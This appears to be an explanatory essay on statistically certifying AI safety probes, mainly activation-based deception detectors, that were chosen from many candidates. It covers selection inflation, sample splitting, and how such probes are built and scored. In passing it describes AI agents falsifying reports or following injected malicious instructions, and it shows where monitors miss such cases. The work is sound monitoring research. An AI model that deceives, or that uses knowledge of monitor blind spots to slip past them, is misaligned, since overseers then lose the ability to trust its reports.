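# Can an AI safety probe chosen on held-out data be certified?

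## What it means to certify a probe that was chosen from many

In AI safety research, a probe is a detector of some named property of an AI model or its output. Most probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each word. A fixed question put to the model or a score on a test can also serve as a probe. The property is often deception. For instance, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes that take in a model's hidden states and return a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model has just stated something it believes to be false. Such probes take little compute compared with a second AI model that reads everything the first one writes, and they can sometimes detect lies that are not evident from the text alone.

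Teams seldom build just one probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs, tried three wordings of the question they append before reading the activations, and searched over training settings. A team's candidate pool is every probe it could have ended up with, including those it tried and dropped. The team then usually scores the candidates on labelled data kept out of training, keeps the best one, and claims that it catches at least a stated share of the bad cases. Whether that claim is valid depends mostly on which data the team used for which purpose.

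A probe outputs a score, and someone has to pick a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Sensitivity (also called recall, or the true positive rate) is the share of deceptive transcripts that the probe flags at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that it flags. Sensitivity means little without the false positive rate, because a probe that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%.

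Both rates change with the threshold, sometimes a lot. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, includes a probe for falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that the probe has a 97.9% chance of scoring a random bad case above a random good one. But at a threshold that flags 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the 37 falsified runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The benchmark counts catches per run but false alarms per turn. If honest turns set off the probe independently of each other, a 2% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about a third of honest 20-turn runs.

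Sensitivity also depends on which statements are labeled deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues include knowing falsehoods but leave out statements that are true but misleading, so a probe with high sensitivity on their labels may still miss some of what people ordinarily call deception. Their dataset holds 163,016 transcripts in 28 evaluation families, each a group of test cases built the same way. One family, for example, takes chats from an existing honesty dataset and adds a follow-up question about whether the answer was accurate. Teams choose among evaluation families much as they choose among probes, and selection distorts the scores in the same way.

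A team chooses among candidate probes using labelled data called the selection split. It then computes the final bound on a certification split, which is labelled data that played no part in any earlier choice and is used only for this purpose. The bound, called the certificate, is a lower limit on the probe's sensitivity for a stated population, with a stated chance of being wrong.

### Fifty equally good probes

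Suppose a team has 50 probes, each with its own fixed threshold, and each truly catches 80% of deceptive transcripts. Not knowing this, the team runs all 50 on the same 100 deceptive transcripts and keeps the top scorer. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the probes make mistakes independently.

The number of hits for any one probe follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and success chance 0.8, so its mean is 80 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$. A given probe reaches 88 hits or more only about 2.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is $1 - (1 - 0.0253)^{50}$, or about 72%. Adding up the chance that at least one probe reaches each score from 1 to 100 gives the winner's expected score, which is 88.5, although its true success rate is still 80%. This gap of 8.5 points is selection inflation, which statisticians call the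 winner's curse, and it arises even when nobody cheats or trains on the test data.

Now the team computes a confidence bound. The standard tool for a proportion is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, write for $k$ hits in $n$ trials and error chance $\alpha$ as

$$L_n(k,\alpha) = \inf\{\,q : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,q) \ge k) \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

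The bound is the lowest true sensitivity that would produce $k$ or more hits at least 5% of the time. For example, a true sensitivity of 0.80 would produce 88 or more hits out of 100 only 2.5% of the time. At 0.81 the figure is 4.3%, and at 0.82 it is 7.1%. It reaches 5% at 0.813, so a team that sees 88 hits announces with 95% confidence that its probe catches at least 81% of deceptive transcripts, when in fact it catches 80%.

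| Hits out of 100 | Chance that one given probe scores this or more | Chance that the best of 50 does | Exact 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 19.2% | over 99.9% | 0.767 |
| 86 | 8.0% | 98.5% | 0.790 |
| 87 | 4.7% | 90.9% | 0.801 |
| 88 | 2.5% | 72.3% | 0.813 |
| 90 | 0.6% | 24.8% | 0.836 |

The bound is wrong when it exceeds the true value of 0.80, which happens at 87 or more hits. A probe that the team named in advance scores that high 4.7% of the time, just within the promised 5% error rate. For the best of 50 probes, the probability is $1 - (1 - 0.0469)^{50} \approx 0.91$. The formula is correct for a single binomial count, but the best probe's score is the largest of 50 such counts, which has a different distribution.

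The example is harsh in two ways. First, real probes often read the same activations and make mistakes on the same transcripts, and the more alike they are, the smaller the inflation (fifty copies of one probe would produce none). Its size in practice has to be measured, and measurements on prompt selection come later. Second, all 50 probes in the example are equally good, so only luck determines which one is selected. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the range between pure luck and a clear winner. They drew one noisy score per candidate, took the highest, and put an ordinary 90% interval around it. With no real differences between the candidates, the interval contained the winner's true value in under 1% of runs. With medium differences it did so in 77.9%, and with strong ones in 88.8%, close to the intended 90%. Selection is therefore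 a much bigger problem for a team choosing among near-ties than for one whose best probe is far ahead of the rest.

### Why a fresh split repairs the bound

Using the same data to pick a question and to answer it is nicknamed "double dipping". Neufeld and colleagues trace worries about it to the 1940s, and the remedy, sample splitting, to at least 1975. The team starts by dividing its labelled transcripts into two disjoint parts, a selection split and a certification split. It can use the selection split however it likes to choose one probe and one threshold. Only after writing these down does it open the certification split and count hits.

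The reason this works takes a few lines. Let $S$ stand for everything that went into the choice: the selection transcripts, the scores, the team's hunches, the discarded ideas. Let $\theta$ be the true sensitivity of the chosen probe at the chosen threshold. Once $S$ is given, the probe is a fixed object and $\theta$ is a fixed number, though an unknown one. The certification transcripts are independent of $S$, so the probe flags each deceptive one with chance $\theta$, independently of the others. Hence the number of hits $K$, given $S$, is binomial with parameters $n$ and $\theta$, which is exactly what the Clopper–Pearson formula needs:

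$$\Pr\big(L_n(K, 0.05) > \theta \mid S\big) \le 0.05 \quad \text{for every } S.$$

A statement that holds for every $S$ also holds on average over $S$. The argument doesn't depend on how many probes were in the pool, so there could have been five or five million instead of 50. It also doesn't depend on whether they came from a textbook, a grid search or another AI system.

The number of deceptive transcripts in a fresh sample is random, because a team draws transcripts first and finds out afterwards which are deceptive. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the bound still holds. If the number of hits is binomial given each possible number of positives, the bound is valid for each of those numbers and therefore valid overall, with the bound set to zero when there are no positives. They also prove that labels from the flagged transcripts alone can never certify how much the probe misses.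 Two datasets could have the same flagged transcripts with the same labels, while every unflagged transcript is honest in one and deceptive in the other. A reviewer who reads only the flagged transcripts couldn't distinguish them. A team that saves money by labelling only what its probe flags can therefore measure the share of flags that are correct, but it has no evidence on sensitivity.

A valid interval can also be built without splitting the data, by using the distribution of the chosen probe's score conditional on its having been chosen. Every transcript can then be used both to choose the probe and to certify it. Neufeld and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The selection rule has to be written out in full, which rules out unrecorded tinkering, and the interval becomes extremely wide when the chosen probe barely beat the runner-up. Sample splitting needs no special mathematics and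 allows any amount of ad hoc exploration, so it suits how people actually build probes.

It also gives a stronger guarantee, because the 5% error limit applies separately to the cases where each particular probe won. The limit therefore holds when probe 17 came out on top and when a mediocre probe got lucky. A simultaneous bound, which is widened to cover all candidates at once, guarantees its error limit only on average over which probe wins. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues with one truly superior candidate, 90% simultaneous intervals were right 98.3% of the time overall but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won, which is when a safety team most needs them to be right. According to the review, reasonable people disagree about whether to insist on the stronger guarantee.

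Using a fresh split leaves less data for selection and usually lowers the reported bound. In the example, the winner is an ordinary 80% probe, so a typical fresh result is 80 hits out of 100, which gives an exact bound of about 0.72. The earlier bound of 0.81 was higher, but it was false because the probe's true sensitivity is 0.80. More certification data would raise the bound at the same hit rate, to about 0.76 for 320 hits out of 400. Transcripts in the selection split contribute nothing to the bound, so using more of them to choose a probe leaves fewer to certify it. Small samples are common. If the 37 falsified runs in *AgentDecept* were an untouched certification split, the 21 catches at the 2% threshold would certify a sensitivity of only about 0.42.

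Splitting also requires fresh data on which the selected candidate can be tested. This is easy for probes, because any probe can score any transcript. But a team that selected one evaluation family from several needs fresh cases from that family, and leftover cases from the others don't help.

### What exactly the certificate covers

Every part of the certificate limits what it claims. In the example, the full certificate would read roughly: "Probe 17 at threshold 0.6 flags at least 72% of the deceptive transcripts in the population from which these 100 were independently sampled, according to a method that errs at most 5% of the time."

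The threshold is one of the certificate's limits. In *AgentDecept*, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% tripled the catches. The certificate also does not cover false alarms, which need a separate bound from fresh honest transcripts.

The population matters because a bound on average performance can be correct even when the probe fails on part of that population. Suppose that deceptive transcripts come in equal numbers from ten evaluation families, and that the probe catches every case in eight of them and none in the other two. Its sensitivity is 80%, so a certificate that sensitivity is at least 72% is correct, even though the probe always misses two kinds of deception. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated neural circuits built from maps of brain wiring, reports a real example and warns readers not to take "certified" to mean more than it does. One of its circuits had an average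 performance loss of 0.0168 over 32 held-out draws, well within the allowed 0.05, but a loss of 0.332 on the worst draw.

Safety test sets often contain many variants of a few templates. A probe that catches one variant will usually catch the others, so counting each variant as an independent sample overstates the evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to divide the nominal sample size by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of cases per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within clusters. If the 100 certification transcripts came from 20 templates with five variants each, and $\rho$ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the sample would carry about as much information as 33 independent transcripts. The bound would drop from 0.72 to roughly 0.65.

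Corrections this large occur in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to just 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a measured correlation of 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The audit reports that its published intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

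A mismatch of units can also make the wanted rate impossible to calculate. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* computes an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from this, which is valid for prompts. However, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The card therefore doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive responses.

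The certificate does not imply that the chosen probe is the best in the pool. In the example, no best probe exists, yet the winner still gets a valid certificate. The pool could also contain a 90% probe that scored poorly on the selection split by chance, and the certificate would be just as valid.

The other claim is that the probe will work on evaluation families that were not in the population. For this claim the unit of sampling is the family, and even a large dataset holds few families. Suppose a probe fixed beforehand met some target on all of 28 families, the number Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled for training. With no failures the exact lower bound is $0.05^{1/28}$, or about 0.90, so the team could certify that the probe meets the target on at least 90% of families. But this bound requires the 28 to be a random sample of all the families that matter, and nobody has a list of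 those families to sample from. Having thousands of transcripts in each family doesn't make up for the lack of a random sample of families.

### How a split stops being fresh

The argument depends on the certification data having played no part in any choice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) observes that people rarely use a held-out set just once. They test many predictors on it and report the best, tune settings against it, select features with it, or check it to decide when to stop training. Each use makes the final predictor depend on the held-out set, which becomes a selection split even if the file is still called "test". Dwork, Feldman and colleagues also designed a mechanism for safely answering many questions from one held-out set, which needs its own section. Testing several finalists on the certification split and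 picking among those that pass is a milder version of the same mistake. *SafeRestore* (2026), on certificates for restoring industrial images, calculates that five separate certificates with a 10% error chance each leave a guarantee of only 50% for whichever one somebody picks afterwards.

Threshold tuning is the form of selection people are most likely to overlook, because the probe itself stays the same. But each threshold is a separate candidate. If a team moves the threshold along the certification transcripts until 88 of the 100 are above it, it has chosen the result, and the binomial argument no longer applies. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the order in which a team will try thresholds among the things to fix before drawing the certification sample. The sensitivity bound still holds if the team sets the threshold using only the honest certification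 transcripts, say to flag 1% of them, because the deceptive transcripts did not influence the choice. The team then needs new honest transcripts to bound the false positive rate.

Near-duplicates across the selection and certification splits break independence even if nobody looks at the certification data before choosing the probe. Suppose that each certification transcript were a light rewording of one in the selection split. The winning probe won because it happened to catch 88 of the originals, so it would catch about 88 of the rewordings and produce the same false bound of 0.81, even though the procedure was followed correctly. Safety data is prone to this kind of duplication. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the items in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, were near-identical to another item at a similarity of 0.95. Duplicates within the certification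 split also make the sample look larger than it is, because each extra copy adds little information beyond the first (*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, 2025).

The usual defence is to group similar items and put each group wholly into one split. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) did this for its later experiments, treating two items as near-duplicates when their sets of three-word sequences overlapped by at least half. A further check across all its splits, ignoring capital letters and spacing, still found 8 pairs split between two of them, including 5 with a member in the evaluation data. These pairs probably changed the results very little, though nobody re-ran the results without them. Word overlap also cannot detect two transcripts that tell the same story in different words, so finding no near-duplicates this way is weaker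 evidence of independence than it looks.

Finally, a team can lose a fresh split by reusing it after a failed test. Suppose a probe scores 0.72 on 100 transcripts when it needed 0.75, and the team reads through the misses, repairs the probe and tests it on the same transcripts again. Those transcripts influenced the repaired probe's design, so the team can no longer use them to certify it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that this problem arises even if the team doesn't read the misses, because learning that a candidate failed already gives some information about where the bad cases lie. The team can still use the opened labels to design its next attempt, but certifying that attempt requires a new set of deceptive transcripts, unless the team wrote a valid plan for repeated looks into the procedure before the first look.

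## Choosing the best of many prompts and the size of the inflation

Researchers have measured selection inflation directly in prompt selection, where someone writes or generates many instructions for a language model, scores each on the same labelled questions, keeps the best and reports its score. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and answering exam questions, and none involves a safety probe. The arithmetic still applies to probes, because a prompt's accuracy, like a probe's sensitivity, is a share of labelled cases. The measured sizes apply less well, because they depend on how alike the candidates are, how close they are in quality and how many labelled cases there are. For sensitivity, only the deceptive transcripts count as cases.

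*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of the same bias in questionnaire design, and Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2023) studies it in choices among job training programs.

### A formula for equally good candidates

Suppose $K$ candidates all have true accuracy $p$, and their scores on $n$ questions have independent errors. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and for moderate $n$ the errors are roughly normal. Candidate $k$ therefore scores about $p$ plus the standard error times $Z_k$, where $Z_k$ is a standard normal variable. The winner is the candidate with the largest $Z_k$, so

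$$\text{inflation} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\; e_K, \qquad e_K = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)] \le \sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

The upper limit on $e_K$ has a one-line proof. For any $t>0$, $\exp(t\,e_K) \le \mathbb{E}[\exp(t \max Z_k)] \le K e^{t^2/2}$, so $e_K \le \ln K/t + t/2$, and setting $t=\sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives the smallest bound, $e_K \le \sqrt{2\ln K}$. This limit is loose at realistic pool sizes. The true value of $e_K$ is 0.85 for 3 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100, while the limit is 1.48, 2.15, 2.80 and 3.03. For the fifty equally good probes discussed earlier, the formula gives 4 × 2.25 = 9.0 points. The exact answer was 8.5, because binomial scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary upwards than the normal curve assumes.

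Inflation grows slowly with the size of the pool. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises it by about 63%. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size $n$, so four times as many questions halve it. But the winner's excess number of hits grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) notes that the first quarter of the observations therefore produces half of that excess.

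Prompt optimisers often use very small samples. *ESPO* (2026) chooses among about 10 prompts using 30 validation examples. If the prompts were equally good, with 80% accuracy and independent scores, the winner's score would be inflated by about 10 points. To counter this, ESPO resamples the 30 examples with replacement 20 times and keeps the prompt that wins most often. This may pick a steadier prompt, but every resample comes from the same 30 examples, so a prompt that did well on them by chance tends to keep winning. In one set of runs in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), six to nine candidates tied for the best score on 16 items, and the optimiser, MIPROv2, kept the first.

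### What a clear leader changes

Inflation is largest when the candidates have equal true accuracy. If two candidates' true accuracies differ by $\Delta$ and their errors are normal, the winner's expected inflation is $s\,\varphi(\Delta/s)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their errors and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With independent errors and a standard error of 4 points each, $s$ is 5.7 points. A tie then gives an inflation of 2.3 points, a true lead of 5.7 points gives 1.4, and a lead of 11.3 points gives 0.3. In a larger pool, the leader needs a bigger margin to keep inflation equally low, because it has to beat the luckiest of the other candidates.

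When candidates differ in quality, the size of the inflation depends on how it is defined. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) defines optimism as the winner's reported score minus the true accuracy of the best candidate in the pool. It separately reports regret, the accuracy lost by picking a worse candidate. Selection inflation, the winner's reported score minus its own true accuracy, is the sum of the two. Optimism can therefore be close to zero even when the score badly overstates the winner's accuracy.

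### What correlated candidates change

Candidates scored on the same questions share some of their luck, since an easy set of questions raises every score. Suppose the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$. Each error can then be written as the standard error times $\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k$, where $C$ is the shared luck. The shared part can't change which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual part contributes to inflation:

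$$\text{inflation} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_K.$$

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* also observes that positive correlation cancels in the score differences that decide the selection. It compares scoring all $M$ candidates on the same $n$ items with giving each its own $n/M$ items. With eight candidates, separate items would make each standard error about 2.8 times larger and remove the helpful correlation. Teams that run every probe on the same transcripts already use the better design.

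*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation that can be used to check the formula. The simulation gives every candidate the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and scores them all on 500 questions of varying difficulty. Because hard questions are hard for every candidate, the candidates' errors are correlated, and the correlation works out at about 0.23.

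| Candidates | Inflation in the simulation (points) | Formula with correlation 0.23 | Formula assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Inflation of four points can make results seriously misleading. In a related simulation with 50 candidates, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time, and the intervals that missed were all too high. The intervals were wider than the winner's score required, but they were centred too high. Zhang and colleagues also compared two systems of identical quality, one that had tried 50 candidates and one that had tried 3. The system that had tried 50 scored higher 94% of the time.

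### The correlated-pools preprint

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures inflation with real prompts and models. It uses four tables that record which prompts got which items right. Together they cover three text classification tasks (SST-2, Subj and AG News) and two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Development sets can be drawn from the tables repeatedly without rerunning the models. The preprint varies the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the size of the development set from 20 to 200 items. Inflation rose with the number of prompts and fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of items. It reached 8.8 percentage points on Subj with 100 prompts and 100 items.

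The preprint also estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 8.8-point inflation. With 100 items, the standard error is at most 5 points, so the inflation was at least 1.76 standard errors. The best of 3.5 independent draws would exceed the truth by only about 0.9 standard errors on average, and it would take about 16 draws to reach 1.76.

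Part of the answer may be that one of the preprint's two estimators, the participation ratio, doesn't measure the number of independent candidates. It is the squared sum of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. In a large pool where every pair of prompts has correlation $\rho$, it approaches $1/\rho^2$, so a value of 3.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. For 100 such prompts, the formula above gives an inflation of 1.7 standard errors, close to what the preprint found. The other estimator works backwards from the observed gap, and it could give a similarly low count if it used $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is 1.58 at $N=3.5$. Either way, it would be a mistake to use the effective count in $e_K$ as if it were a number of independent candidates. The preprint also claims that correlation pushes inflation above the independent case, but in the formula positive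 correlation always lowers it.

The effective count seems useful for correcting scores. The preprint compares six ways of reporting the winner's score: no correction, a simple split of the development set, a correction based on the full pool size, one based on the effective count, cross-fitting (which alternates the halves used for choosing and scoring) and a bootstrap. The correction based on the effective count matched or beat all the others on mean squared error. The one based on the full pool size overcorrected enough to do worse than no correction. This makes sense if both count-based corrections subtract $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors, because the winner from a pool of 105 would then lose 3.05 standard errors, while the worst measured inflation was probably not much above 1.8.

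Subtracting the expected inflation from the winner's score corrects it on average, but the result will still exceed the true accuracy about half the time. A certificate has to keep that chance to about 5%. The effective count is also estimated from data, which adds uncertainty.

The source of the prompts also affected the effective count, but the result went against the preprint's hypothesis. Prompts written by a language model had an effective count of 1.7% to 4.1% of their number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations. Some of this difference could be due to group size, because the effective count levels off as a pool grows, which makes larger groups look less diverse. If the finding holds, a team that asks one model for fifty probe questions will get less inflation than the number fifty suggests, but also have less chance of finding a question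 that is really better.

### Does correlation make the problem negligible?

Probes that all read the same activations may make nearly the same mistakes, which would reduce the inflation from the winner's curse. The formula shows how similar the probes must be for the inflation to be negligible. For equally good probes, $p(1-p)(1-\rho)$ is half the share of deceptive transcripts on which two probes disagree. A team can estimate that share, $d$, from its selection data, and the inflation becomes $e_K\sqrt{d/(2n)}$. The table applies this to 50 probes with a true sensitivity of 80%, scored on 100 deceptive transcripts. It uses the normal approximation, which slightly overestimates the inflation.

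| Correlation between probes | Transcripts on which two probes disagree | Inflation (points) | Chance that the winner's "95%" lower bound is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 9.0 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6.4 | 47% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 4.5 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 2.8 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.9 | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the probes give the same verdict on almost 97% of deceptive transcripts, but the winner's score is still inflated by nearly 3 points, and its bound is wrong more than three times as often as stated. For correlation alone to bring the inflation below one point, two probes would have to disagree on fewer than about 1 in 250 transcripts.

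So the objection holds for near-copies, such as one probe trained with several random seeds that barely change it. It can also hold at lower correlations if there are thousands of deceptive transcripts or one probe is far better than the rest. It fails for a pool that mixes layers, training sets and probe designs, particularly when there are only a few dozen deceptive cases. If a pool contains many copies of a few different probes, its average correlation may look high, but the winner still benefits from the luck of the best group.

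Correlation among the candidates also doesn't reduce the error they share from being scored on the same sample, which can be large. In some of the runs in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, before any selection, the starting program's validation score was off by between −30 and +7 points across different 16-item sets. Even fifty identical probes need a confidence bound, which will be wide if the sample is small.

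### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN, a reporting method for use after a prompt search has ended. The search uses its own development data to produce a shortlist, which the team freezes. In their main experiments, the shortlist held 10 prompts from a random search or 6 from DSPy, a framework that writes and tunes prompts automatically. The team evaluates the prompts on a separate pool of questions.

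1. SIREN randomly divides the evaluation pool into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. It scores every shortlisted prompt on the scoring half and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, which gives a prompt with score $s_k$ a weight proportional to $\exp(s_k/\tau)$.
3. It averages the prompts' scores on the held-out half using those weights. The result is the expected accuracy of a lottery that deploys one prompt at random, with the weights as probabilities.
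4. It repeats this for 10 random splits and averages the results.

Luck on the scoring half doesn't inflate the reported score, as with any fresh split. In the simulation with equally good candidates, SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.3 points of the true value for every pool size.

The confidence interval comes from a multiplier bootstrap. For each question $i$, SIREN computes a contribution $\psi_i$, which measures how the question moves the final estimate, both through held-out scores and through the weights. It then draws an independent standard normal multiplier $\zeta_i$ for each question and computes

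$$G^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \zeta_i(\psi_i - \bar\psi),$$

where $M$ is the number of questions. The spread of $G^*$ over 2,000 such draws sets the width of the interval, and nobody has to rerun the search. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 questions, the 95% intervals contained their target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time.

The method needs smooth weights. If each split picks only the top scorer, a tiny change in scores can switch the winner, and the bootstrap does not capture that variation. With two nearly equal candidates, coverage fell to 89.8% when each split picked the top scorer, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with softmax weights.

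However, a smoother lottery favors the best prompt less. The main experiments used $\tau = 1$, at which a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, so the lottery is close to picking from the shortlist at random. The headline results come from eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. On average, the naive winner's score exceeded the soft lottery's accuracy, which served as the reference value, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on subject and search method. This gap overstates the inflation because it includes the real difference between the best prompt and a mixture containing bad ones. For one model, the best prompt scored 32.4% and the lottery 21.3%. With over 1,200 questions and 10 prompts, luck could account for only about 2 of those 11 points.

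Zhang and colleagues make this point too, and add a comparison in which each method is judged against its own target. The naive winner's score was then off by 0.22 points on average. Using the naive winner also gave the right answer on whether tuning beat the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases, the same number as SIREN. The 0.22 probably understates the inflation, because the "fresh" data were redrawn from the same table of scores, so any luck already in the table counted as true accuracy. The simulations are therefore better evidence of inflation than the MMLU-Pro results.

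### The procedure and the probe have different error rates

SIREN's broader aim is to evaluate a whole tune-then-deploy procedure. Zhang and colleagues define its performance as

$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}}, \hat a(B;D))\big],$$

where $D$ is a development sample, $\hat a(B;D)$ is the prompt that a search with budget $B$ returns from it, and $\mu$ is that prompt's expected score on a new question $W^{\text{new}}$. The average runs over new questions and over new development samples, each of which might produce a different winner. A certificate for a chosen probe averages only over new cases, with the probe held fixed.

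Suppose a team's procedure returns a probe with 90% sensitivity in 70% of runs and one with 60% sensitivity in the rest. The procedure's average sensitivity is 81%, and with enough data the team could estimate that average very precisely. But the team deploys only one probe, and if it is the 60% probe, it will miss about 40% of deceptive transcripts rather than the 19% implied by the average. A certificate computed on a fresh split would reveal the problem because it applies to the deployed probe.

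SIREN's formal guarantee covers only the soft lottery over one frozen shortlist, which is narrower than $\theta(B)$. Zhang and colleagues tested how closely the two agree by rerunning a search ten times, on five development samples with two random seeds each. The lottery from one fixed run scored 0.47 points below the average score of the prompts the reruns returned, with a 95% interval from 2.98 points below to 1.89 above. This interval is too wide to show agreement within the one-point margin they had set in advance. The guarantee also holds only as the evaluation pool grows large, whereas the exact binomial bound for a fixed probe is valid at any sample size, including a few dozen deceptive transcripts.

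A procedure-level number is still right for some decisions. A company that retrains its probe for every new model would want to know how well its pipeline does on average, and a researcher comparing two search methods also needs an average, because a single run could be lucky. But to certify the specific probe it is about to deploy, a company still needs transcripts that neither the search nor SIREN has used.

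## Deception and evaluation-awareness probes chosen on validation data

Building an activation probe takes more decisions than writing a prompt. Teams usually make these decisions by comparing scores on a selection split, which they usually call validation data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) build the instruction-pair probe, a common type of deception probe, as follows.

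1. They take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. One opens with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. They run the model on both conversations and record its activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe reads one layer.
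3. They average the vectors over the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply check whether the statement is true.
4. They fit a logistic regression. It finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that the score $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)})$ is near 1 when the averaged vector $a$ comes from a deceptive conversation and near 0 when it comes from an honest one.

A team can vary each step, for example by rewording the instructions, using other facts or reading another layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compare four ways of reducing a reply to one vector (the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted average) and four architectures. One architecture is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and so needs no separate reduction method. The other three can each use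 any of the four methods, which makes 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 designs.

Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions and had 12 sets of facts, five rules for selecting tokens and three layers to choose from. Even with a fixed architecture and threshold, these options allow 57 × 12 × 5 × 3 = 10,260 different probes, of which they trained 2,000.

A team with very few positive examples may be unable to choose a probe on validation data. Tyagi and Heimersheim study training with as few as one to ten positive examples and use no validation set in their main results, because holding any examples back would leave too few for training. They fix the training settings beforehand instead, which also prevents the choice of settings from inflating the score.

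### AUROC and sensitivity can disagree

Most of these comparisons use AUROC, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of a random deceptive case and a random honest one. No threshold appears in the formula, which is convenient for research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of how different kinds of lies appear in activations, uses AUROC as its main measure for this reason and leaves strict limits on false positives to future work.

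A certificate concerns a probe's sensitivity at one threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee any sensitivity there. Suppose that 8% of honest transcripts score above every deceptive transcript, and the other 92% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of honest transcripts is higher than every deceptive transcript's score, so the probe detects no deceptive transcripts.

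In one of Gao's tests, a probe for detecting when AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in their data had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms. Gao had required 40 bad cases beforehand, so the test was slightly too small. A probe with a true sensitivity of 7% would miss all 38 about one time in sixteen, but even 7% would be too low for deployment. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% of bad cases, respectively, at the 5% false-alarm threshold.

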